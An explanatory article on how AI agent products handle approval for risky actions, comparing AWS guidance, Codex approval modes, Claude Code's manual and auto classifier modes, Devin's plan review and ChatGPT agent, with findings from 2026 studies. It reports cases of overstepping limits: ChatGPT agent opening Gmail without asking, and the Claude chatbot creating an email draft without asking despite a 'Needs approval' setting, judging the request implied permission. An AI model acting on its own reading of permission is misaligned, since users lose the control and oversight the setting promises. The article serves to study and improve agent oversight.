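AWS advises developers to sort actions by their impact and whether they can be reversed. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions alone, informs an operator about medium-risk ones, and needs approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. Coding agents often sort actions by how far their effects reach instead.

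According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex has three common approval settings. With "untrusted", it asks before running any command outside a trusted set. With "on-request", it works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. With "never", it doesn't ask. Users can send the questions to themselves or to the reviewing agent.

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most file edits, shell commands and network connections. In auto mode, now the usual default for interactive sessions, the classifier decides. By default it blocks actions such as permanently destroying files that existed before the session, changing live systems, and force-pushing. A user can lift many of these blocks, normally for one action only, by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" isn't enough because it doesn't name the branch.

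A user can also forbid an action in conversation, for example by telling Claude to wait for a review before deploying. Anthropic warns that the classifier may lose such an instruction when the software condenses the conversation, as happened to Summer Yue's instruction in OpenClaw. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule.

Some products ask for approval of larger units of work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how the coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and then of the finished code changes. This reduces the number of questions and uses the kind of review in which Claude Code's users objected most often. But a plan to "remove old data" doesn't show which rows the agent will delete, so an irreversible step still needs its own check.

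Outside programming, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* says that ChatGPT asks permission before "actions of consequence", and OpenAI's help page adds that the user must watch the agent on some websites. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users had less control than such descriptions suggest. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting, and they found no way to approve any of these actions in advance. In agent mode, which runs a remote browser, they could not set permissions at all, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking, although it needed permission to do so in chat mode.

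They also found that the Claude chatbot sometimes acted without asking when the user had chosen "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft after deciding that the request implied permission. A draft is easy to undo, so the decision was reasonable in itself. But the setting is supposed to make Claude ask first, and the user had no way to know that it would sometimes assume their approval instead.

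Rules based on reach can also miss local actions that are irreversible. In Claude Code's "acceptEdits" mode, the agent can delete files in the project folder without asking, even untracked ones that version control can't restore. If the agent saved a copy first, the files could be recovered and it wouldn't need to ask.
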